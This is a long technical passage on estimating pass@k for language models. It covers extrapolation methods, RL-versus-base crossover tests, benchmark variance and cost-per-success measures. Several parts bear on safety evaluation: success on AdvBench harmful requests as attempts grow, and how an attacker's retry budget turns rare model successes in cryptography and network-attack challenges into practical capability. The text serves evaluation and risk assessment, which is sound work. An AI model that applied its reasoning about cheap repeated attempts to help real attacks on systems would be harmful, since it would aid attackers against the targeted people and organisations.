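where B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The evaluator finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely, and then calculates the forecast:

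extrapolated pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

For example, α = 0.2 and β = 0.8 give an average success rate of 20 percent and forecasts of 46 percent for pass@10, 66 percent for pass@100 and 78 percent for pass@1,000. At large k, the failure rate is proportional to k^(−α), so this model always implies a power law.

Kazdan and colleagues also make more attempts at hard tasks. Their procedure always picks the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. The results can be used in the statistical model because it allows a different n for each task. In a simplified calculation, they show that the ideal number of attempts at a task is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k − 1). That number is largest at p = 1/(2k), or 0.05 percent for k = 1,000. Knowing whether an easy task has a success rate of 25 or 75 percent doesn't help forecast the result of 1,000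 attempts, because the AI model will almost certainly solve the task either way.

Kazdan and colleagues tested the Beta–Binomial method on problems from MATH and CodeContests and on harmful requests from AdvBench, with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem as the reference. In the main comparison, each method had 10,000 attempts in total, or roughly 50 to 100 per problem, and predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000. The Beta–Binomial forecasts were the closest to the reference, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. The fit from *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* was consistently too low at large k. Regression often predicted scores above 100 percent because Kazdan and colleagues write it as a plain power law in the score itself, and a power law has no upper limit. This doesn't discredit Brown and colleagues' formula, which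 can't exceed 100 percent.

They report exact errors only for artificial data. In one test, 64 problems had success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the evaluator had 256 attempts to predict pass@1,000. Taking the square root of the published errors gives the typical miss in percentage points:

| Method | Equal attempts per problem | More attempts at hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Beta–Binomial | 0.4 | 0.2 |
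| Earlier distribution fit | 17 | 5 |

An even spread is a beta distribution with α = β = 1, so the method's assumption was exactly right in this test. On the real data, Kazdan and colleagues had difficulty separating the benefit of the extra sampling from that of the better model. They also acknowledge that if the true success rates don't follow a beta distribution, the forecast can settle on a wrong value no matter how many attempts the evaluator makes.

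### What n attempts per task can determine

All these methods assume something about the distribution of success rates, because the data don't fully determine it. Singh and Singh show that with one attempt per task, an evaluator learns only the average success rate. Even a million tasks would not distinguish a model that solves every task 10 percent of the time from one that always solves a tenth of them and never solves the rest. A second attempt at each task would distinguish these two models, because only the first would sometimes succeed once and fail once on the same task, but some other pairs of models would still look the same.

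Three attempts per task leave the same problem. Suppose that for one model the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while another model has a rate of 21.1 percent on half the tasks and 78.9 percent on the other half. Both models will get zero, one, two and three successes on exactly a quarter of the tasks each, apart from chance variation. Their failure rates then separate:

| Attempts, k | Even spread | Two groups of tasks |
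|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 1.0% | under 0.0001% |

One model's failure rate can follow a power law while another's falls exponentially, yet an evaluator who makes only three attempts per task could not tell the two models apart, however many tasks she added. Singh and Singh construct such a pair for n = 64.

If p is the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, the results of n attempts per task determine the first n moments of the distribution of p, which are the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n. The average failure rate after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which expands into a sum containing every power of p up to p^k. If k is at most n, the data determine all the averages needed. If k is larger, the averages of p^(n + 1) up to p^k are missing. The first n moments and the fact that every p lies between 0 and 1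 limit the values these averages can take, so the result is usually a range. Adding tasks makes the known moments more precise, but determining higher moments requires more attempts per task.

To see how wide the range is in practice, Singh and Singh took the success rates from Brown and colleagues' 10,000 attempts as the truth. They calculated what an evaluator would observe with 16 or 64 attempts per task and an unlimited number of such tasks, and then found the lowest and highest failure rates at k = 1,000 that fit those observations:

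| Benchmark and model | Failure rate at k = 1,000 | Range from n = 16 | Range from n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts, the ratio of the highest possible failure rate to the lowest ranges from 1.5 on CodeContests to more than 2,600 on MATH with the larger model. These ratios are a poor guide to the uncertainty in pass@k. For the larger model on MATH, pass@1,000 could be anywhere from 92 to almost 100 percent, a narrower range than the 22 to 50 percent on CodeContests.

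With 64 attempts the ranges become very narrow. The uncertainty comes mainly from tasks with success rates between about 1/k and 1/n, which the model usually fails in n attempts but often solves in k. However, the number of such tasks doesn't determine the width of the ranges. On GSM8K, a single problem with a success rate of 0.13 percent accounts for essentially all the failures at k = 1,000. Its effect is easy to separate from that of the other problems because they all have success rates above 20 percent.

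### Forecasts and intervals from real samples

Singh and Singh also fitted the Beta–Binomial model to the results for n = 64. For this comparison, they replaced the raw success rates with smoothed ones, because a task with no successes in 10,000 attempts may still have a rate above zero. On GSM8K, the model forecast a failure rate of 0.001 percent at k = 1,000. The reference value was 0.21 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.09 to 0.38 percent, so even the bottom of the interval was more than 85 times the forecast. A smooth curve fitted to 126 fairly easy problems gives almost no weight to one very hard problem. On MATH, the forecasts were too high, at 8.7 and 4.3 percent, compared with reference values of 6.6 and 3.0 percent.

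The GSM8K forecast for pass@1,000 was off by only 0.2 percentage points, an error that hardly affects a benchmark score but would badly mislead someone who needs to know how many tasks remain unsolved. The test gave every problem the same number of attempts, so it did not cover Kazdan and colleagues' full method, which would have used a large share of the attempts on the one hard problem.

Smoothing changes the estimated failure rate on CodeContests, where Llama-3-70B never solved 87 of the 140 problems. Assigning those problems a success rate of exactly zero gives a failure rate of 71.3 percent at k = 1,000, while using the smoothed rates gives 67.8 percent. Even with 10,000 attempts per problem, the estimate therefore varies by 3.5 points depending on how unsolved problems are treated.

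The narrow ranges for n = 64 contain no sampling error, because they suppose an unlimited number of tasks. For a real evaluation, Singh and Singh offer a simple interval that needs only the share of tasks on which all n attempts failed. Let the Clopper–Pearson interval for that share run from L to U. For any k of at least n, the average failure rate then lies between

L^(k/n) and U

with at least the same confidence. The upper limit holds because more attempts can't increase the failure rate. The lower limit is what the failure rate would be if all tasks were equally hard, which is the case in which extra attempts help most.

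If a model fails all 16 attempts on 30 of 100 tasks, the 95 percent interval for the share of tasks it fails this way runs from 21.2 to 40.0 percent. This puts pass@32 between 60.0 and 95.5 percent. For pass@1,000, the lower limit is still 60 percent and the upper limit is practically 100 percent. These ranges are wide because they ignore how often the model solved the other tasks, but unlike a forecast, they don't assume a shape for the distribution of success rates across tasks.

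The theorem and the interval also assume that attempts at a task are independent and have a constant success rate, that every task receives the same number of attempts, and that the tasks are random draws from a larger population. The theorem does not apply in a few special cases. If every task has a success rate of either 0 or 1, for example, two attempts per task are enough to determine pass@k for every k.

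Singh and Singh point out that a fixed list of tasks is formally different, because each task's results give information about that task's success rate, p. This helps little in practice, since 16 failures in 16 attempts at a task are compatible with any success rate from zero to 17 percent.

Power-law and Beta–Binomial forecasts may still be accurate despite the theorem, and good predictions of attempts that the evaluator held back are evidence that they are. That evidence supports the model's assumption, which the original n attempts alone could not confirm.

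Information other than success counts can also help. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple predictor to estimate a model's success rate on a question from the model's internal activations, then calculated pass@k from that estimate. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, its typical error for a single question's pass@64 was 5 to 12 percentage points across three models. Treating the outcome of one attempt as the success rate gave errors of 21 to 39 points. The predictor's error was smaller at k = 64 than at k = 1, probably because most questions have a pass@64 close to 100 percent. The result therefore doesn't show that the predictor can identify tasks a model solves once in a thousand attempts.

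### A projected ceiling on FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) used extrapolation to ask how many problems a model could ever solve. Epoch AI, the research organization that maintains FrontierMath, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 32 times on 290 problems from the benchmark's first three tiers:

| Runs | Problems solved | pass@k | Gain from doubling, in points |
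|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 |

Each gain was about one point smaller than the last. If that continued, the next doubling would add 0.5 points and later ones nothing, so Epoch AI estimated a ceiling below 50 percent. Other patterns fit the later rows about as well. If each gain were 70 percent of the one before, further doublings would add 3.5 points in total, and the ceiling would be just under 50 percent. If the gain stayed at 1.5 points, there would be no ceiling, and pass@1,024 would be about 54 percent. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can't rule out slow growth without a limit. Singh and Singh's simple interval for pass@1,000, which assumes no pattern, runs from about 40 to almost 100 percent.

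As a check, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems from the 125 that no model had solved in any run, and all of the attempts failed. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5 could solve many of the 125 with 100 more attempts, but ten is a small sample. If it could solve about a quarter of them, which is about 30 problems or a tenth of the benchmark, a random ten would still include none of those about 5 percent of the time. The check also left out 31 problems that GPT-5 had failed but another model had solved, and those were probably the ones GPT-5 had the best chance of solving.

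The ceiling also depends on what "within reach" means. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem in which the model gets each step right half the time. The model would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it, and Epoch AI would still count the problem as within reach. With 132 attempts, the model would fail every time in 88 percent of cases.

Epoch AI then pooled all 127 of its runs of various models and found that 165 of the 290 problems, or 57 percent, had been solved in at least one run. To project a ceiling for the whole group, it added 7 percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web, and 6 points for all the other models, which gave the limit of 70 percent. The 6 points were a guess, because Epoch AI had no comparable series of runs for those models.

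Finally, it allowed for faulty problems. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2 percent of them, raised the figure to 10 percent to be cautious, and concluded that about 20 percent of the benchmark was probably impossible to solve. The 10 percent allowance was far too small, since a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the first three tiers and removed 5.

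The corrections hardly affect the 57 percent, which counts answers that matched the key, although a few of those matches may have been on faulty problems. They affect the projected ceilings much more. If the answer key is wrong, the scorer rejects every correct solution, and the curve flattens even if the model can do the mathematics. Brown and colleagues found that the only GSM8K problem that Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed 10,000 times had a wrong answer in the key. The ceilings of 50 and 70 percent may therefore be reasonable estimates of what the old scorer would have accepted, but they are less reliable as limits on what the models could solve. The changelog does not give the number of faulty problems among the 125 that no model had solved.

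Scores from later models don't test the ceiling for the models of October 2025, because a new model has its own success rates. Even if a later model solved nearly every problem, that ceiling could still be right. Testing it would require running the 2025 models again on the corrected problems. For any improvement in later scores, Epoch AI suggests checking how much comes from problems that some model had already solved, which would mean better reliability, and how much from problems that none had solved, which would mean new ability. Now that the problems have been corrected, apparent new ability could also come from a repaired answer key.

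## When is a difference between two models at large k real?

One model can beat another at pass@1 and lose to it at pass@100, because at large k the score depends mostly on tasks that the models rarely solve. The best-known case concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training method that rewards final answers that pass an automatic check. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained in this way with the base models they came from, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*

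### A dispute about crossing curves

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) describes the plot at the centre of the debate, in which the trained model leads at k = 1 but the base model has overtaken it by k = 256. Yue and colleagues found this pattern with all six reinforcement-learning algorithms they studied. They inferred that training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions that the base model could already produce, and adds no new abilities.

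Wen and colleagues blame the metric, arguing that many of the base model's extra successes rest on faulty reasoning. Lucky guesses could also raise its score. *ProRL* (2025) instead attributes the result to too little training, and claims that longer training on more varied subjects lets a model solve new problems. Both sides accept that the curves cross, but Yang asks whether the crossings are larger than chance would produce.

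### Why separate error bars are not enough

A crossing means that the trained model is better at a small k and worse at a larger one, so an error bar at a single k can't establish it.

Error bars at many values of k add little, because the estimates at neighbouring values reuse the same attempts. Suppose the base model solves a hard problem once in 256 attempts and the trained model never does. That one success raises the base model's estimate for the problem by 100/256 at k = 100, 101/256 at k = 101, and 1 at k = 256. A single lucky attempt therefore raises the whole right-hand side of the curve, and a lead at fifty neighbouring values of k is hardly more evidence than a lead at one.

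Checking each k separately also raises the overall chance of a false crossing above the 5 percent allowed at each k. The Bonferroni correction is too strict here because the estimates at different k nearly duplicate one another. In a simulation based on one pair of models, Yang found that a Bonferroni-corrected test detected a real loss only 11 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for a test that accounts for the overlap.

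### A band for the whole curve

Yang's method gives both models the same problems and works with the difference between their scores:

D(k) = pass@k of the trained model − pass@k of the base model

The calculation has four steps:

1. For each problem, estimate D(k) at every k with the standard pass@k formula. The average over problems is the estimated difference curve, and the spread among problems gives a standard error at each k.
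2. Simulate the sampling error. Draw one random number per problem from a normal distribution, multiply that problem's whole curve of deviations from the average by it, and combine the results into one simulated error curve. Yang repeats this 4,000 times.
3. For each simulated curve, record its largest deviation from zero at any k, measured in standard errors. Find the value that 95 percent of these maxima stay below.
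4. Draw a band that extends that many standard errors above and below the estimated difference curve.

Using one random number per problem for every k preserves the correlation between results at different k. This produces a simultaneous band, which contains the entire true curve in about 95 percent of evaluations if there are enough problems. A crossing is supported only if the whole band is above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k. The band also gives a range for the first k at which the trained model falls behind.

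A separate one-sided test checks only whether the trained model is worse at one or more values of k. This test alone can't establish a crossing, because a model that is worse at every k would give the same result.

### Public models and token limits

Yang applied the method to nine public models, comparing each with its own base model on 1,000 mathematics problems. The maximum response length ranged from 3,000 to 16,000 tokens (word fragments), depending on the model. Four of the nine were SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used as primary evidence. The estimated curves of all four crossed those of their base models, at values of k between 25 and 74, but only the 7-billion-parameter model met the criterion. Its band was below zero only from k = 114, and by less than 0.1 percentage points.

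Even that result is weak given the number of tests. If none of the models really fell behind, nine independent tests at the 5 percent level would still produce at least one false alarm 37 percent of the time. Yang used the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are several tests. The 7B model's p-value was 0.017 and needed to be below 0.01, so the only crossing that had met the criterion was not significant after the correction.

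Yue and colleagues could still be right about these models. At k = 128, the base model led by 2.5 points at 7B, 1.7 at 14B and 2.1 at 32B, and differences of about 2 points were significant in Yang's later test on new problems. The first test also had little power in some cases. For the model from *ProRL*, it had only a 21 percent chance of detecting a loss of the estimated size, and raising that to 80 percent would have taken about 8,000 problems instead of 1,000.

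The token limit had a large effect on the results. If a response reaches the limit before giving an answer, the scorer counts it as a failure. Base models often write longer or less disciplined solutions, so a tight limit usually hurts them more. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three limits:

| Token limit | Base attempts cut off | DeepScaleR attempts cut off | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at largest k | Crossing |
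|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 points | +0.5 (k = 64) | none |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 points | −1.1 (k = 256) | visible but not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 points | −1.5 (k = 64) | supported |

Raising the output limit so that the base model could finish its answers removed more than half of DeepScaleR's apparent advantage at pass@1. It also revealed that DeepScaleR did worse than the base model at large k.

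A token limit can also distort the comparison in the other direction. On programming problems, a 2,000-token limit cut off 50 percent of the base model's attempts and 61 to 82 percent of the attempts by two trained models. Under that limit, both trained models scored below the base model at every k up to 64. With an 8,000-token limit, both trained models led at pass@1, and neither had a supported loss at any k.

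### New problems and longer runs

For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data, and raised the limit to 32,768 tokens. Four trained models and their base models made 128 attempts at each problem:

| Trained model | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at k = 128 | First k at which it falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | between 11 and 61 |
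| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | between 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | 34 or later, if ever |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | 6 or later, if ever |

Both trained 1.5B models have supported crossings. The limit still cut off 7.8 percent of their base model's attempts and under 1 percent of the trained models' attempts. This put the base model at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why the base model won at large k, but it could have exaggerated the trained models' early lead. Yang found that DeepScaleR's crossing would remain supported even if 83 percent of the base model's failed, cut-off attempts had succeeded.

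The ProRL-1.5B result is evidence against the claim that longer training prevents a crossing, at least in competition mathematics. It doesn't show whether such training helps in other subjects. It also doesn't address Wen and colleagues' objection, because the scorer checked only final answers.

The results don't support a loss for either 7B model up to k = 128, although one could still appear at larger k. The 7B models were also trained differently from the smaller ones, so the comparison doesn't show that size caused the difference in results.

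Yang trained five more models from a single base, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, to compare training methods directly. Four used GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, with different settings. The fifth used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate written solutions. All six models, including the base, made 256 attempts at each of 3,000 new problems. Yang then sampled another 4,096 attempts per model on each of the 700 problems that at least one model had solved no more than eight times. The other 2,300 were easy enough that leaving them out could change the difference by only about 0.002 points.

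All four GRPO models led the base model by a wide margin at k = 1, fell behind it between k = 178 and k = 234, and still trailed by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000 at k = 4,096. The SFT model stayed ahead of the base model throughout and led by 24 problems at k = 4,096.

The evidence for the GRPO losses is weaker than Yang's summary suggests. Yang writes that all four fall behind and stay behind, but only one has a crossing supported by the band, and at k = 4,096 all four bands include zero. The SFT model's lead is significant at every k, but part of it could come from the 3,072-token limit used in these runs. In Yang's earlier test, a limit of about that length cut off 12.8 percent of the attempts by a Qwen2.5-Math base model. The runs were also short compared with DeepScaleR and ProRL, which trained for 17 to 30 times as many steps.

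### Which problems the trained models lose

With 128 attempts per problem, D(128) is the number of problems that only the trained model solved, minus the number that only the base model solved, divided by the total number of problems. On the 1,060 competition problems, Yang counted 33 that the base model solved and DeepScaleR did not. A difference of −2.0 points then implies that DeepScaleR solved about 12 that the base model did not.

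These 12 problems matter for Yue and colleagues' inference because a crossing shows only that the base model solves more problems at large k. The trained model can still solve some that the base model fails. But the 12 problems don't prove that the trained model has a new ability. The base model's 128 failures on each problem are compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3 percent, so it might have solved them with more attempts.

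Chance also accounts for some of the 33 losses. The base model solved 27 of the 1,060 problems exactly once in 128 attempts, and DeepScaleR failed every attempt at 59 percent of those. A model whose success rate stayed at 1 in 128 would still fail all 128 new attempts 37 percent of the time.

Other losses are too large to be luck. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. At the base model's rate, the chance of 128 failures in a row is less than one in a million. In the earlier test at 16,000 tokens, ProRL had lost 22 problems, and 13 of them remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each.

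On the lost problems, the trained models usually finished their solutions, but the same wrong answer made up 51 to 88 percent of attempts, compared with 32 percent on similarly hard problems they could still solve. Yang also gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution written by the base model. ProRL reached the right answer in 6 of 256 attempts when given the first 2,048 tokens, and in 44 of 256 when given the first 4,096.

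Yang concludes that training improves performance on most hard problems but ruins it on a small minority, and notes that the crossings vanish when the lost problems are removed. At k = 128 this is guaranteed, because removing every loss leaves only gains and ties. The contrast between equally difficult problems is better evidence for Yang's explanation.

### More tasks or more attempts

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between more tasks and more attempts at each task. Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance of an average success rate over m tasks with n attempts each:

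variance = (between-task variance + within-task variance / n) / m

The between-task variance is the variance of the true success rates p across tasks. The within-task variance, the average of p(1 − p), comes from the randomness of single attempts. More attempts per task reduce only the within-task term, while more tasks reduce both.

If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the between-task variance is 1/12 and the within-task variance is 1/6. With 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error is 6.8 percentage points. Doubling the attempts per task lowers it to 6.6, and unlimited attempts would lower it only to 6.5. Doubling the number of tasks instead lowers it to 4.8.

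Treating all the attempts as independent makes the standard error too small. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 attempts per task, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 7.3 points with the correct formula and 2.5 points when they pooled the 400 attempts.

The same decomposition applies when comparing two models, except that the between-task variance is now the variance of the difference on each task. Using the same tasks for both models makes this variance smaller, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other and much of the variation cancels. At k = 128, DeepScaleR lost 33 problems out of 1,060 and gained 12, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points and the net loss of 2 points is clear. If the models had attempted separate sets of 1,060 problems and scored 90 and 88 percent, the standard error would have been about 1.4 points, and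 the same loss could easily be chance.

Yang calculated the chance of detecting DeepScaleR's loss at the 16,000-token limit with a total of about a million attempts across both models. At the stricter 1 percent level, 4,000 problems with 128 attempts per problem for each model would detect the loss 88 percent of the time, while 1,000 problems with 512 attempts would detect it only 49 percent of the time.

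Extrapolating to a k larger than n requires more attempts per task, because adding tasks can't reveal success rates too low to show up in n attempts. When Yang used the first 256 attempts per problem to predict the differences at k = 4,096, the central estimates had the wrong sign for the SFT model and one GRPO model. Evaluators should therefore first make n at least as large as the largest k they want to compare, then use the rest of the budget for more tasks. If the claim is about one particular task rather than a population of tasks, only more attempts at that task will help.

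A report must also state which kind of claim its error bars support. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning on the 507 business tasks from *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Training raised pass@1 by 3.9 to 14.5 points in the five business settings, with standard errors of 0.8 to 1.2 points. The randomness of 20 attempts per task would alone produce almost exactly those standard errors. They therefore seem to omit the between-task term and apply only to these 507 tasks, not to business tasks in general.

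At k = 5 and k = 20, Milletarì and Kundu found no significant difference between the two versions. They interpret this to mean that training helps the model solve tasks it could already solve more reliably, but adds few new ones. The result fits that explanation, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two versions solve equally many tasks.

### Ranking models without pass@k

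Hariri and colleagues recommend replacing pass@k with Bayes@N for ranking models. Bayes@N estimates the average success rate and its uncertainty from N attempts per question. With a uniform prior and pass-or-fail scoring, the estimate for a question with c successes is (c + 1)/(N + 2), and the model's score is the average over all questions. The resulting ranking always matches the pass@1 ranking. The advantage over plain accuracy is an uncertainty estimate that doesn't shrink to zero when every attempt fails. The method can also handle answers with more grades than pass or fail.

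To compare two models, Hariri and colleagues divide the difference between the models' scores by the square root of the sum of their variances. A result of 1.645 corresponds to 95 percent confidence in the order. They also offer a simpler but stricter rule, which is to declare no winner when the two intervals overlap. If the models have equal standard errors, their 95 percent intervals overlap until the scores differ by 3.9 standard errors, while the first method requires a difference of only 2.3. Both methods treat the questions as fixed, so they can show which model is better on this test but not on similar questions.

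Hariri and colleagues tested how many attempts different scoring methods need to produce a stable ranking. In simulations, they replaced the models with 11 sets of 30 biased coins whose true averages they knew. They then ranked 11 real models on four sets of competition problems, with 80 attempts per question. On problems from HMMT, a student competition, the Bayesian ranking took about 44 attempts per question on average to settle into its final order, compared with about 70 for the best version of pass@k. On problems from BrUMO, another competition, the figures were 27 and 49. On the 2025 AIME, no method's ranking settled reliably within 80 attempts.

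Even the better method needs many attempts to separate similar models. In the simulation, two sets of coins had average success rates of 60.8 and 62.1 percent. With 80 attempts per question, the method ranked them correctly 84 percent of the time. It needed about 199 attempts per question to reach 95 percent.

However, these experiments favour the Bayesian score by design. The reference ranking for the real models was their pass@1 ranking after 80 attempts, and the true ranking of the coins was also based on average success. The tests therefore measured how well pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8 predict a pass@1 ranking, and pass@1 unsurprisingly predicts it better. Hariri and colleagues also observe that all the methods eventually agree on the ranking, but this need not hold for other models or larger k. For example, DeepScaleR beats its base model at pass@1 but loses to it at pass@128, and more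 attempts would only make both results more certain.

If evaluators drop pass@k, they lose the information about rare successes that the dispute over reinforcement learning depends on. In Yang's test on new problems, all four trained models have higher average success than their base models, but the averages don't show that DeepScaleR and ProRL can no longer solve some of the problems. That loss matters less when the ranking is for people who will use the models without retries.

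A Bayesian analysis can estimate pass@k too, but the prior matters much more. After 128 failures in 128 attempts, a uniform prior still gives a task an expected pass@128 of 50 percent. Hariri and colleagues suggest using results from related models as a prior, such as the base model's results when evaluating a trained version. In their simulations, a little prior data improved rankings based on few attempts, but 16 attempts' worth made rankings based on more attempts worse. In the dispute about reinforcement learning, using the base model's results this way would also assume part of the answer, because it pulls the trained model's estimated success rates towards the base model's.

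## What does a low success rate mean for a dangerous capability?

A model that succeeds at an attack 1 percent of the time is nearly useless to an attacker who gets one try, but dangerous when an attacker can try a thousand times unnoticed. An evaluator therefore has to decide which attacker's number of attempts k should represent before using a pass@k score to judge risk.

### Choosing k from the threat model

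A threat model describes who might misuse a system, what they want, and what obstacles they face. The relevant number of attempts, k, depends on what each attempt requires, what happens after a failure, and whether the person can recognise a success.

Cost limits the number of attempts. An actor with $1,000 can afford 1,000 attempts at $1 each but only 25 at $40. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, at least one success is almost certain in 1,000 attempts but has only a 22 percent chance in 25.

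A failure can also end the operation. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of closing off the attack, for example because defenders notice it. After every attempt the actor has succeeded, has lost the opportunity, or is back at the start, so the chance of eventually succeeding is

p / [p + (1 − p)d]

| Chance that a failure ends the operation (d) | p = 1% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
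| 0.1% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 9% | 91% |
| 100% | 1% | 50% |

If every failure ends the operation, the chance of success is pass@1. A success rate of 1 percent per attempt gives a good chance of eventual success only if each failure has less than about a 1 percent chance of ending the operation.

*When Success Rates Mislead*, an essay by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes two extremes among attackers. Attackers with limited resources may target many systems at once, retry after failures, face few consequences and hide among the false alarms that defenders already sort through. A skilled group, often working for a state, may instead want access to one particular live system, where a failed attempt can alert the defenders or cause a political crisis. In the second case, Irregular considers the chance of success within a few attempts more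 important than cost. If the group has to succeed several times without a single failure, the right measure is pass^k.

An attacker who tries once against each of 1,000 targets, with an average success rate of 1 percent, will succeed ten times on average, however much the targets differ. The average success rate is therefore enough to estimate the damage from a wide campaign, but the risk to a particular target from repeated attempts depends on the pass@k for that target.

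Retries are also less useful to someone who can't recognise a success. An attacker can usually see whether an intrusion worked, but a person with a hundred different answers to a scientific question may need an experiment to test each one. METR (2026), in a July survey of capability metrics, recommends counting all such costs, not only the price of running the model. If an answer costs $1 to generate and $200 to test, and 1 percent of answers work, a success costs $20,100 on average, compared with $100 if testing is left out.

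### Expected cost per success

Irregular proposes reporting this average cost alongside the success rate. It calculates the expected cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. Erol, El and colleagues (2025) had already defined the same quantity in *Cost-of-Pass* as the expected cost of one attempt divided by the success rate, p. The two definitions agree because a success takes 1/p independent attempts on average. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) similarly argue in *Beyond Success Rate* that security benchmarks should measure economic efficiency as well as success.

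Irregular gives two examples from its own private challenges, both for an unnamed state-of-the-art model:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Network attack | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Irregular, a commercial evaluator, concludes that evaluators should treat a challenge as "practically solved" when a slim chance of success translates into a manageable cost. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes Irregular as a testing lab that works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, and Irregular says several leading AI developers use its evaluation platform. Irregular has a business interest in how developers measure risk, but readers can check this argument for themselves.

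The expected cost is an average, so an actor who budgets exactly that amount may still fail. If the published rates are right, $1,000 pays for 262 attempts at the cryptography challenge, which gives a 99 percent chance of at least one success, but only 24 attempts at the network challenge, which gives a 64 percent chance. Raising the chance on the network challenge to 95 percent would take 71 attempts and cost about $2,900.

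### How uncertain the cost is

With no successes, the metric is undefined because it divides by zero, so Erol and colleagues set the cost to infinity and treat the task as infeasible for the model. That is correct if p is zero, but a hundred failures at $1 each show only, with 95 percent confidence, that a success costs at least $34 on average. Irregular calls a lack of successes a "likely capability threshold" and asks evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up. Failure after spending $10,000 is much better evidence of a limit than failure after spending $2.

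A single success gives a number, but not a stable one. Each of the following results gives an estimated cost of $100, and the intervals come from dividing the cost of one attempt by the Clopper–Pearson limits for p:

| Result at $1 per attempt | Expected cost per success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 100 attempts | $100 | $18 to $4,000 |
| 3 successes in 300 attempts | $100 | $35 to $480 |
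| 10 successes in 1,000 attempts | $100 | $55 to $210 |

Irregular doesn't give the number of runs behind its two examples. A rate of 4.16 percent would fit one success in 24 runs or two in 48. If there was one success in 24 runs, the interval around $965 would extend from about $190 to $38,000. A small criminal group could easily afford the lower figure but perhaps not the higher one, so "practically solved" would be too strong a conclusion from that result alone.

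The estimated cost per success also can't exceed the evaluator's total spending, because she divides that total by at least one success. Suppose a success costs $1,000 on average and she makes 100 attempts at $1 each. About 90 percent of such evaluations will find no success, and the other 10 percent will report a cost of $100 or less. If she tests many tasks and reports the cost only for those with a success, she will make rare abilities look cheaper than they are. Scoring failures as successes also lowers the estimate. At $1 per attempt, a false-success rate of 0.1 percent makes a model that can't do the task appear to succeed once per $1,000.

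### Is a cheap success a solved task?

For attackers who can retry freely, Irregular's argument is sound once the success rate is well established. A rule that requires more frequent success would miss many tasks these attackers could complete. For example, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI study, counts a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of five runs solve it. This protects against lucky results, but a task with a 4.16 percent success rate would meet the criterion only 1.6 percent of the time.

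A low rate may also rise quickly. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that leading models' average success rate on a set of hard private challenges was near zero until mid-2025 and about 60 percent by late that autumn. The averages cover different models and agent software, so they don't isolate the improvement in any one model. But they show that an ability can go from rare to common within months, which is a good reason to investigate the first few successes.

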